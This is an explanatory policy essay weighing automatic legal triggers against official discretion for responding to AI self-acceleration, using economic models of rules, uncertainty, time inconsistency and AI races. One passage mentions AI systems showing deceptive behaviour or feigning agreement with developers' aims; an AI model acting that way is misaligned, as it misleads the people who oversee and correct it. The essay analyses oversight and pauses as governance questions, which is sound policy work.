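# Automatic triggers or discretion when the remedy for AI self-acceleration is unknown

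## The argument and its terms

AI self-acceleration occurs when AI systems do enough AI research to speed up progress in the field, and the faster progress then produces systems that speed it up further. Some people who fear this want governments to commit in advance to a specific response if AI systems begin to speed up AI research beyond a set point. Others object that nobody knows which response would work, so governments should keep the discretion to choose one later. The first group answers that a government with that discretion will do nothing.

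Many writers call AI self-acceleration "recursive self-improvement", though some reserve that name for its end point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the mechanism as a loop. AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software matters most in the near term, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development done by AI on its own, with people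 supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

That figure measures automation, and AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much if the remaining tasks caused delays. Chan and colleagues list several such constraints: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however clever the researchers are. Whether the feedback loop would overcome these constraints depends in part on the returns to research effort, which determine whether fully automated research would speed up or fade. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an "intelligence explosion", their term for years of advances made in months or less, but that newer systems are probably getting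 close.

### Triggers, remedies, rules and discretion

A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that calls for a response when it is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wants the law to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A company that has a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. Here the trigger is the arrival of a new model, and the response is a delay of known length. A government could also tie a trigger to a measurement, for instance by requiring companies to report what share of their research AI performs and acting when that share passes one half.

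The remedy is the action meant to slow the acceleration, stop it or make it safe. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider several: a cap on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, monitoring of automated research as a condition for continuing it, isolated networks for some tests and deployments, and the power to pause particular research workloads in data centres. For most of these, someone has to decide how far to go as well as whether to act, such as how large a rise to allow or how long a pause should last.

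A rule is an advance commitment to a stated response if a trigger occurs. Discretion lets officials choose a response, or none, after the trigger occurs. Supporters of rules and supporters of discretion can agree on a trigger and still disagree about what should follow. The term "red line" obscures this disagreement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told the researchers they interviewed that a red line is a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response". This definition includes a trigger but does not specify the response. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports a somewhat more specific proposal, in which AI companies would prepare a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors.

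Partial commitment falls between a full rule and full discretion. It fixes some of the response, such as its timing or minimum strength, and leaves the rest open. One version requires officials to take a holding action at once, which is a temporary, reversible step that gives them time to choose the lasting remedy.

### The argument for discretion and the reply

The argument for discretion goes like this:

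1. A rule fixes a response before the trigger occurs.
2. A fixed response helps only if it is the right one.
3. Nobody now knows which response is the right one.
4. So a government should leave the choice open until the trigger occurs.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote, "We do not know what the optimal standards and safeguards are." Ball doubted that officials could design any of them well and thought an attempt would be more likely to worsen safety practices than improve them. Ball also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

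That expectation supplies a premise the four steps need but do not state. Leaving the choice open helps only if officials will know more when the trigger occurs than they do today, and will know it soon enough to use it.

Step 2 is also a stronger claim than it looks. The "right" response might mean the best one, or merely one that beats what would otherwise happen. If the ideal wait between models were 60 days, a rule requiring 30 would be wrong but still better than no wait, while a rule requiring three years might be worse than none. So the step holds for responses that are wrong by a wide margin or in the wrong direction. Such responses exist. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly made mechanism could let a government slow every developer except a favoured one.

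The reply grants that the remedy is unknown and attacks the idea that officials will use their freedom well:

1. Discretion is worth only what officials do with it once the trigger occurs.
2. At that moment the cost of slowing down is immediate and falls on whoever slows, while the benefit is uncertain, comes later and goes to everyone.
3. Rivals may not slow down, which raises the cost further, and doubt about the remedy always supplies a respectable reason to wait.
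4. So officials who are free to choose will respond later, or more weakly, than they themselves would have judged right beforehand.

Step 4 describes inaction drift. Step 3 relies on race pressure, which is what a company or country expects to lose if it slows down and its rivals do not. People inside and outside the industry describe that pressure. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives. The same month, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin judged that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even as rival companies called for one. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* says of governments that, as of August 2025, almost everyone in power seemed to imagine that somebody else would solve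 the problem.

Martin and Amodei describe incentives, and the complaint about governments is an impression from before the events of 2026, so none of this measures drift. A government that has not acted may have drifted, or it may never have believed in the danger.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Remedy uncertainty means that someone writing the rule would not know which remedy would work or how strong it must be. People in this debate often confuse it with doubt about whether acceleration has begun or how dangerous it is.

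Whether AI self-acceleration has begun is an empirical question. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. This is good evidence of faster progress at one company, but it does not settle whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that experts have not agreed on signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this difficulty was inherent,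 because making a red line more concrete moves it further from the abstract risk it is meant to address.

Opinions about the danger differ too. In those interviews, 20 of 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, though one company researcher thought the world might cross a threshold such as automated AI research and find it "not that big of a deal". The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), and the interviews were held in August and September 2025, before the jump in Anthropic's figures.

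Doubts about whether acceleration has begun and whether it matters are not a special problem for rules, because an official with discretion must judge both questions too. A trigger is partly meant to deal with such doubts by delaying the response until there is evidence. Several complaints about red lines in the interviews concern where to put the trigger, a problem that would remain even if everyone knew the perfect remedy. One researcher said that a line set too early could handicap beneficial work, and that one set too late would be useless when needed.

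Even if everyone agreed that a trigger had been met, they could still doubt which remedy would work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funds the Institute for Security and Technology project, said that "no one is quite sure" which governance or control frameworks would effectively reduce the risks.

Choosing a remedy doesn't settle how strong it should be, either. Amodei would have companies wait weeks or months before a new model works on its successor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Both take the danger seriously and want to slow down, but they differ on how much. The difference can't be expressed as a simple ratio, because Amodei is describing a wait before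 each model and Lifland a slowdown that lasts years.

### From one premise to opposite conclusions

People who accept step 3 of the argument reach quite different conclusions, which suggests that the step doesn't lead directly to discretion.

In 2024 an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, examined if-then commitments, which in Holden Karnofsky's formulation say that if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. The article supported the idea but called it "premature to enshrine particular if-then commitments in law". The author thought too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to mitigate them. Only the last of these is remedy uncertainty. The author still wanted the law to make companies write commitments and keep them, because companies under competitive pressure ignore promises that nobody enforces, and because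 a legislature that waited for a dangerous capability might need another 24 months to act. The article therefore contains both a premise of the argument for discretion and a good part of the reply to it.

Some advocates of a pause start from the same ignorance but reach the opposite conclusion. They suggest that a careful person writing commitments in 2020 would have promised to stop if AI systems showed deceptive behaviour or feigned agreement with their developers' aims. Systems have since done these things, or come close, and nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate. These advocates therefore conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what is warranted and the companies have fully implemented it.

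The disagreement is over what should happen by default while nobody knows the remedy. The *Transformer* author would let development continue under commitments that the companies write for themselves, while advocates of a pause would stop it. Not knowing the remedy does not justify either default without a further premise about which mistake would do more harm, or which would be easier to undo.

Supporters of a pause also face uncertainty about the remedy. They need not name the lasting fix, but they must still believe that a pause would provide useful time and that rivals would not simply take the lead. To address this difficulty, Lifland proposes that companies pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and that the United States then seek a deal. If China proved determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without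 losing the race. Amodei, in the passage that Lifland disputes, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Others start from the same premise and reach intermediate positions. Ball would have expert third parties check whether companies follow their own published safety plans, with no government standards for now. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from significant uncertainty about how best to govern advanced AI. They recommend that governments prepare to regulate by gathering information, hiring experts and obtaining flexible legal powers, while avoiding heavy burdens on companies. They say this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may have too little time left. Their proposal leaves governments discretion but requires them to do a good deal beforehand.

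### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the wider form of this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that recommends no particular policy. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. If policymakers act early on weak evidence, they risk ineffective or harmful interventions, which they may entrench, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues write that the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited.

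With an automatic trigger, nobody has to accept today that the danger is real, because the response starts only when there is a sign that it is. But someone still has to choose the response today, on weak evidence about remedies. Discretion postpones that choice too, at the risk of acting too late. Faster self-acceleration makes that risk worse, because more progress happens during each month of delay. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence emerges, which leaves open how much of the activation should be automatic.

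Several kinds of evidence could change people's minds on this. Researchers can use formal models to work out how wrong a fixed response can be before discretion does better, given how much officials learn while they wait and how far their choices drift. They can also measure AI research to test whether the remedy is as unknown as step 3 requires. If some measure slowed progress tolerably well under every plausible account of how AI research works, a legislator would not need to know which account is true.

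Drift is harder to observe. A late response does not prove it, because officials may have learned in the meantime that the danger was smaller than they feared. The response has to be compared with what the same officials judged right beforehand. Banking supervision and epidemic control can provide some comparisons, since authorities there have worked both with and without written triggers. AI companies that published their own thresholds can provide others. The pressure that makes officials with discretion wait may also lead officials bound by a rule to suspend it, repeal it or redefine the trigger just before it is met. That would be a problem for the reply, and the same records can help show whether it happens.

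## Formal theory: when an unknown remedy makes discretion better

The argument for discretion depends on the premise that a fixed response helps only if it is the right one. For remedies that come in degrees, such as a wait between models, the benefit depends on how far the response is from the ideal. Simple algebra shows when officials choosing later would come closer to that ideal than a rule written today.

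### Errors of strength

Suppose nobody knows the ideal strength of response when the legislature writes the rule. The legislature has a best guess, and the ideal strength varies around that guess with variance V. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a variance of 9 means the guess is typically off by about 3.) Suppose also that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, whether the response is too strong or too weak. Economists often assume this because it keeps the algebra simple and makes one large mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

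The legislature does best to fix the response at its best guess, and its expected loss is then V.

Officials with discretion can learn something before they act. Let s be the share of the variance that their learning removes. What they still don't know costs them (1 − s)V. Inaction drift then makes them act more weakly than they should, by an amount b, which adds b² to the loss. So the comparison is:

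- Rule: V
- Discretion: (1 − s)V + b²

Discretion does better only when sV, the value of what officials learn before acting, is greater than b², the loss from their drift.

With V = 9 and b = 2, the losses look like this:

| Share learned before acting (s) | Loss under the rule | Loss under discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 10.75 |
| 0.44 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |

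In the top row, officials learn nothing, so they know no more than the legislature did, and their drift adds to the loss under discretion. A larger V raises both losses equally, so uncertainty about the remedy is not by itself a reason to prefer discretion.

Not knowing the remedy is a reason for discretion once officials can expect to learn something, so people who stress how little anyone knows about remedies have a point. If V were 100, learning a tenth of it would be worth 10, which is more than the loss of 4 from drift.

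Under the same assumptions, a rule set at the legislature's best guess may miss the ideal, but its expected loss is lower than that of doing nothing unless the best guess is zero. If the best guess is a strength of 6, for example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 6² + 9, or 45, compared with 9 for the rule.

This simple version favors the rule by assuming that the legislature writes down its honest best guess, but lobbying could weaken the rule as well. If the legislature wrote a rule 2 units weaker than its best guess, the rule's expected loss would rise to 13, and discretion would be better with any learning.

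It also favors discretion by assuming that officials always drift by the same amount. Suppose instead that they act exactly as they should half the time and fall short by 4 the other half. Their average drift is still 2, but the average loss from it is 8 instead of 4, because large errors count for more. Officials who learned four-fifths of what there was to learn would then have an expected loss of 9.8, and the rule would be slightly better.

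### Learning in time

The share s covers only what officials learn between the legislature's last chance to revise the rule and when they act. The legislature can put anything it learns earlier into the rule, and anything researchers discover after the decision comes too late to help under either arrangement. So a research programme that would identify the best remedy in ten years gives no reason to prefer discretion if the trigger occurs in one year.

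A rule can also use later information, as long as the legislature can describe that information beforehand. A law might require a 30-day wait between models and double the wait whenever measured progress had reached twice its earlier rate. Suppose officials would learn four-fifths of what there is to know, and half of this consists of measurements that a law could specify. A rule tied to those measurements reduces its expected loss by a share of 0.4, from 9 to 5.4, which is now slightly better than the 5.8 under discretion.

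Discretion keeps an advantage when people learn something that nobody could have described in advance, such as a remedy that someone invents the month before. It is hard to say how much of the learning would be like that, but in a field this young it could be most of it.

### Remedies of uncertain effect

So far the unknown has been the ideal strength. A legislature may also doubt how well a remedy works per unit of strength, and economists have studied this problem since Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that such doubt changes the best policy. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the result in a compact form. A policymaker sees a gap, x, between some quantity and its target. Each unit of policy closes the gap by k on average, but the true effect varies around k with standard deviation σ. The loss is the square of whatever gap remains.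 The best response, r, is then:

r = x / (k + σ²/k)

Take a gap of 10, with an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a response of 5.

A response of strength r leaves an average gap of 10 − r. It also adds a variance of r², because any error about the effect grows with the strength of the response. The expected loss is therefore (10 − r)² + r². Doing nothing gives a loss of 100. A response of 10 closes the gap on average but adds a variance of 100, so the loss is again 100. A response of 5 gives 25 + 25, or 50.

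If the standard deviation were 2, the best response would drop to 2, and if it were one half, the best response would rise to 8. The best response stays above zero as long as the average effect is positive, even though the remedy may backfire. If the effect follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the remedy has a 16% chance of widening the gap.

Doubt about effectiveness is thus a reason for a smaller response, but not yet for discretion, because the legislature already knows enough to write the formula into law. It can require officials to measure the gap and respond at half strength. Officials with discretion would do better only if they had learned more about the remedy since the law passed.

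Barlevy's version contains a second unknown, a disturbance that moves the outcome whatever the policymaker does. The best response stays at 5 however large this disturbance might be, because it makes the outcome less predictable without making a strong response any riskier than a weak one. For AI, this means that not knowing how fast research would accelerate if left alone is a poor reason for a weaker remedy, and a worse one than not knowing what the remedy does, provided that the estimate of that speed is as likely to be too low as too high.

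Central bankers have emphasized this advice to be cautious. In March 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended moderation by saying "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) quote the remark in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* and show how such caution can be self-defeating.

They point out that inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be. Suppose a shock threatens to push inflation 10 units below target, and the central bank, with the same numbers as before, always closes half of the gap it sees. It plans a response of 5, which leaves a shortfall of 5. But people foresee that shortfall and set their prices accordingly, so the gap becomes 15. The bank now plans a response of 7.5, and people foresee the remaining shortfall of 7.5. If expectations feed into inflation one for one, the process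 settles only when the gap has grown to 20. The bank then responds with 10, as it would have done had it ignored its doubts, but inflation is still 10 below target. If the bank had committed to a response of 10 from the start, it would have hit the target on average.

Dupraz and colleagues call this the "cautiousness bias" and conclude that a central bank would often do better to commit itself in advance. They attribute the bias to discretion, under which the bank treats expectations as given each time it decides, even though its habit of caution shapes them.

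AI companies might behave a little like those price-setters. A company that expected a weak response to the trigger would have more reason to invest in automated research beforehand, which would leave the officials with a larger problem. This is only an analogy, and the effect is probably weaker than in the inflation example, where expectations directly affect prices. The effect would still be a reason not to let officials known to be timid decide how strong the response should be.

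### When doubt calls for a stronger response

Caution isn't always the right response to uncertainty, even when nobody anticipates it. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because a firm response reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters still called for a weaker response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding to work by Craine in 1979 and lists several later models that confirm it.

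Barlevy's simplified model shows where the asymmetry comes from. Each period's shock is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus new noise. The policymaker must act before seeing the new shock, and offsets a fixed fraction, a, of the old one. If ρ were known to be 0.7, the best choice of a would be 0.7. Suppose instead that ρ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal odds. The average is still 0.7, but the best choice of a rises to about 0.82. Choosing 0.7 would be off by 0.2 either way, but the error does more damage when ρ is 0.9, because shocks build on one another and grow large, and a response that is too weak does a lot of harm over time. When ρ is 0.5, shocks fade quickly, so overreacting does much less harm.

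Doubt about AI self-acceleration is partly of this kind. Nobody is sure whether a burst of AI-driven progress would fade or feed on itself, and a weak response would do the most harm if the progress fed on itself. This result therefore fits the case for firm rules fairly well, though not perfectly. Shocks in Barlevy's model always die out eventually, while people who fear an intelligence explosion have in mind a process that doesn't.

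All these calculations require probabilities, and a legislature may feel unable to assign any to an event without precedent. Some economists have therefore borrowed a method called robust control from engineering. The policymaker lists the possible cases without saying how likely each is, works out the worst loss each policy could produce, and picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest.

Early applications of robust control to monetary policy, by Sargent and by Giannoni among others, recommended stronger responses than policymakers would choose under certainty. Some economists thought this contradicted Brainard. Barlevy argues that the difference came from the problems chosen for these applications. Sargent studied uncertain persistence, where minimising the average loss also favours a stronger response. In the example above, with ρ at 0.5 or 0.9, the robust choice of a is about 0.77,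 which again exceeds 0.7. Giannoni studied a central bank unsure of the trade-off between output and inflation. Its response was stronger only for output, which it protected more firmly while letting inflation move further from target.

In Brainard's own setting, robust control can mean doing nothing. If the gap is again 10 and a unit of policy might close it by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the robust response is 10, the same as under certainty, because it makes the worst undershoot and the worst overshoot equal. If the effect might instead be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, the robust response is zero. Any positive response could then widen the gap, so a policymaker who cares only about the worst case does nothing.

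This is a formal argument for holding back when the remedy is unknown, but it applies only if the policymaker cannot rule out that the remedy makes matters worse and refuses to consider how likely that is. Barlevy also points out that the robust response can change abruptly. If the remedy's effect lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the robust response to a gap of 10 is 10. If the range widens slightly, to between −0.01 and 2.01, the response drops to zero. The worst-case losses are 98 and 100, so a small difference in worst-case loss switches the policy from full strength to nothing. A legislature would want a stronger reason for refusing to write a rule.

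### Remedies that differ in kind

All these models put the response on a single scale, so a policymaker unsure between two strengths can choose one in between. But remedies for self-acceleration don't all lie on one scale. A policymaker unsure whether to pause research at the leading companies or set up a programme to isolate and monitor automated research may not be able to compromise by doing half of each.

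Suppose there are two remedies, each equally likely to be the right one. Compared with doing nothing, the right remedy is worth +10 and the wrong one −15. A rule that mandates either remedy has an expected value of half of 10 minus half of 15, or −2.5, so the legislature would do better to write no rule.

Suppose instead that officials choose the remedy when the trigger occurs, by which time they will know more. They pick the right remedy 90% of the time, but they drift, acting on only 30% of the occasions when they should. The expected value when they act is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so the expected value of discretion is 0.3 × 7.5 = +2.25. Discretion is clearly better than the automatic trigger here, even though the officials usually fail to act.

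In this example the argument for discretion succeeds completely, and the reply about drift can't overturn it. Officials who acted on one occasion in a hundred would still do better than the rule. Drift reduces what discretion is worth but never makes the fixed remedy a good idea. (A law that obliged officials to act and left them the choice of remedy would be worth the full 7.5, which is one attraction of partial commitments.)

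The result depends heavily on the −15. If the wrong remedy were merely useless, fixing a remedy in advance would be worth +5, against 2.7 for the reluctant officials, so the rule would be better. The two arrangements break even when the wrong remedy's harm is about 4.9, roughly half of what the right one achieves. An opponent of rules therefore has to show that a mistaken remedy would do real damage, beyond wasting time and money.

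Some remedies could make things much worse, such as a pause that bound only the more careful companies and handed the lead to a less careful one. But the −15 measures harm relative to doing nothing, so it depends on how bad doing nothing would be. If unchecked self-acceleration would probably end in disaster, a mistaken remedy has less scope to make things worse than if acceleration would be mostly beneficial. People who disagree about rules may often be disagreeing about how dangerous self-acceleration is, in which case arguing about remedy uncertainty won't settle the matter.

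The example also works only if officials learn a good deal. The legislature starts at a 50% chance of picking correctly, but acting has a positive expected gain only if that chance is above 60%. At 55%, officials would still do better to leave the problem alone. This again raises the question of what would improve their accuracy from 50% to 90%, and how long that would take.

### When to work out the content of a law

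Legal scholars have analyzed this choice by comparing costs. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content the legislature works out before people act, with standards, whose content a court or agency supplies afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because somebody must decide later what counts as excessive.

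Rules usually cost more to create than standards, since someone has to study the problem and settle the details in advance, but standards cost more to use, since everyone who wants to obey or apply one must work out what it requires. Kaplow's analysis therefore depends largely on how often the law will apply. Suppose it costs 100 to work out the law's content in advance and 10 to do so in each case. If a thousand similar cases are coming, the legislature should pay the 100. If only three are coming, it should let the courts spend 30. A standard is also more attractive when cases vary widely, because a rule would require a separate study for each unlike case, and some of those cases will never occur.

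The take-off of AI research seems to be the kind of event for which, under Kaplow's test, the response should be decided later. It may happen once or never, and it could take many forms, so a legislature that worked out a detailed response to each form would waste most of its effort.

Amodei's proposed wait would apply more often, each time any company had a new frontier model. This happens several times a year and in much the same way each time. On Kaplow's reasoning, a repeated, uniform event like that is a good candidate for a rule, and a better one than a trigger that depends on AI doing half of a company's research, although both are automatic triggers.

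Kaplow's framework also leaves out two things that matter here. First, it deals mainly with the cost of deciding, but when the stakes are this high, studying remedies beforehand costs little compared with the harm from choosing badly. Second, and more seriously, it assumes that a standard will be applied, as when a judge rules on a driver's conduct, whereas those with discretion over AI are free to decide nothing. The case for settling the content afterwards depends on somebody settling it, and the people who want automatic triggers doubt that anybody will.

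Kaplow also notes, in favor of rules, that when people can easily find out what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is set only after they act. Under a rule, a company deciding whether to hand more of its research to AI would know what would happen at the threshold. Under discretion it would have to guess, and a hopeful company might guess that nothing would happen.

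Kaplow also separates the question of when to settle a law's content from the question of how detailed to make it. A legislature can write an elaborate rule and an official can make a crude decision, so a fair comparison assumes the same level of detail for both. Critics of rules tend to merge the two questions by comparing a crude rule with a subtle official.

### Time to learn after the trigger

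How much officials could learn about a remedy after the trigger depends on how long they can wait, and self-acceleration makes each month of waiting more harmful. Suppose that each month of study removes a tenth of the original variance of 9, which lowers the expected loss by 0.9. If a month's delay adds 0.5 to the loss, officials should keep studying. If faster progress raises that figure to 1.5, they should act at once on what they already know. Their share learned is then close to zero, and with a drift of 2 their expected loss is 13, compared with 9 under the rule.

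A careful trial of a remedy might take six months. If AI research is running at four times its old speed, two years' worth of progress will happen before the results come in.

Learning might speed up as well. AI systems that can do AI research can presumably do some research on remedies, and Ball's expectation that advanced AI will change which safeguards are possible also suggests this. If learning sped up as much as AI progress, officials would lose nothing. But parts of the work would take about as long as before, because officials have to obtain data from companies, and governments have to consult each other and pass laws. A legislature that needed 24 months, as the *Transformer* article warned it might, would still need about 24 months.

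The value of discretion also depends on when the legislature acts. If the share of Anthropic's research led by AI kept rising in a straight line at its pace from March to August 2026, it would pass one half in about January 2027. A legislature that passed a law shortly before then would know nearly everything that officials would know on the day of the trigger. For discretion to be valuable, officials would have to learn more after that day, when delay does the most harm. Discretion would have looked better in 2020, when a legislature would have been guessing about systems that did not exist.

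Officials who watched events after the trigger would learn whether the acceleration was continuing. They would learn much less about how a cap or a pause would affect it, because a remedy's effects show up mainly when somebody tries it. They could also ask companies, which know more about their own research than any official does, but a company that expects to bear the cost of a remedy has an incentive to overstate that cost.

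How much officials learn may depend less on how long they wait than on whether anyone has tried a remedy on a small scale before they need it. Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a little evidence from such a trial if the company reports how much the wait delays its next model.

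## Formal theory: bias toward waiting and partial commitments

The loss comparison took the officials' drift, b, as given, without explaining why capable officials with good intentions would respond more weakly than they had planned. Economists have several models of how this can happen, though in some of them officials can also respond too strongly.

### Plans that look worse when the day comes

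The simplest cause of delay is impatience. Suppose slowing AI research causes a loss of 10 whenever officials do it, and each month of delay adds 3 to the total. The officials give full weight to losses this month and half weight to later ones, perhaps because a successor will bear some of them. Acting now counts as a loss of 10. Acting next month means a loss of 13, which counts as only 6.5, so they wait. A month later, they make the same comparison and wait again.

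Before the trigger, when all these costs lay in the future, the same officials would have given the costs of both options half weight. They would have preferred acting at once (5) to delaying (6.5), so the delay is drift by their own standards. Officials who understood their own habit would do somewhat better. They would accept a delay of three months, which counts as 9.5, but not four months, which counts as 11.

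Perfectly patient officials can also abandon a good plan. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The government wants nobody to live there, so its best plan is to convince people that it will never build dams. But people know that once houses exist, the government will find them worth protecting, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even if policymakers are not "stupid or evil", because each decision is the best one available at the time.

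Until then, economists had found it hard to say what a rule could add, because officials with discretion could apparently adopt any policy that a rule would have required, as Stanley Fischer pointed out in 1988. But the flood plain example shows that a policy affects what people do beforehand only if they believe officials will carry it out.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a slowdown would prevent 6 units of harm. It would cause 4 units if companies still do most of their research in the old way, but 8 if they have reorganised around automated research. Companies that expect a slowdown don't reorganise, so the slowdown remains worthwhile. But if they expect leniency, they reorganise, and officials then find that a slowdown would cause more harm than it prevents. The officials therefore do nothing, as the companies expected.

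In the best-known application, however, discretion leads to too much action. Central banks can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, use a simple version in which the loss from inflation is half its square and each point of unexpected inflation brings a fixed benefit, say 4. The bank then does best to choose 4% inflation, whatever people expect, because beyond that point, more inflation adds more loss than benefit. People can work this out, so they expect 4%. Employment therefore doesn't rise, and the country bears a loss of 8 that a bank bound to zero inflation would have avoided.

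Kydland and Prescott also suspected that companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls later. Once the wells exist, a government is tempted to treat their owners harshly. A government might likewise be tempted to seize AI companies or tax them heavily after they had spent their money on data centres, and companies that foresaw this would invest too little.

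Time inconsistency supports automatic triggers if slowing down becomes more expensive as companies come to depend on automated research, but not if that dependence mainly makes companies easier to exploit. Anyone who cites it in favour of triggers has to show which of these is true of AI.

Kydland and Prescott's case for rules holds even when policymakers know what their policies will do. They added that until economists understood business cycles, active attempts to smooth them might be dangerous, and that steady policies such as constant tax rates would be safer. Amodei's fixed wait before each new model is closer to that advice than a strong response that begins at a threshold would be.

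### Delay that hides a mistake

Officials may also wait because acting would expose an earlier error. In a 1993 model by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, the public cannot see how well a bank regulator monitors banks, so it judges the regulator by results. Closing a failing bank suggests poor monitoring, so a regulator who cares about reputation keeps it open longer than is good for the public.

Suppose closing the bank now costs the public 4. If the regulator leaves it open, the bank has a 40% chance of recovering and a 60% chance of failing later at a cost of 10, so waiting costs 6 on average and the public would prefer closure. But closure is certain to reveal the regulator's mistake, while waiting leaves a 40% chance that nobody finds out. If the regulator counts exposure as a loss of 10, its expected loss is 4 + 10 = 14 from closing and 6 + (0.6 × 10) = 12 from waiting, so it waits. It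 would do the same for any reputational loss above 5, even while giving full weight to the public's losses.

An official who had approved a company's safety plan, or assured the public that AI self-acceleration was years away, would be in a similar position when the trigger was met. One who had warned about it for years would have the opposite incentive, because a strong response would look like vindication. The model therefore predicts a bias toward waiting mainly among officials whose past decisions would look bad.

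Some waiting is also justified. Morrison and White (2011), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, study a regulator who keeps a weak bank open because closing it would make depositors doubt the regulator's other banks, which could spread a crisis. Waiting can then be best for everyone. An outsider who saw only the delay could not tell this regulator from the one in Boot and Thakor's model.

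### A model of the AI race

These models have one decision-maker, but race pressure needs at least two. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure for AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

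A successful system is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n when there are n teams, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the two are equal:

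s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of one half, each chooses complete safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill, rather than skimping on precautions, then decides more of the races.

Every team in this model knows the odds, makes its best choice and sticks to it. Binding one team in advance would do that team little good, because it would win only one race in eight if it insisted on complete safety while its rival stayed at one half. A government could solve the flood plain problem by binding itself, but the solution to a race has to bind the rivals as well.

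Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. A government that wanted to tie a trigger to each company's progress might therefore do better to collect the figures confidentially than to publish them.

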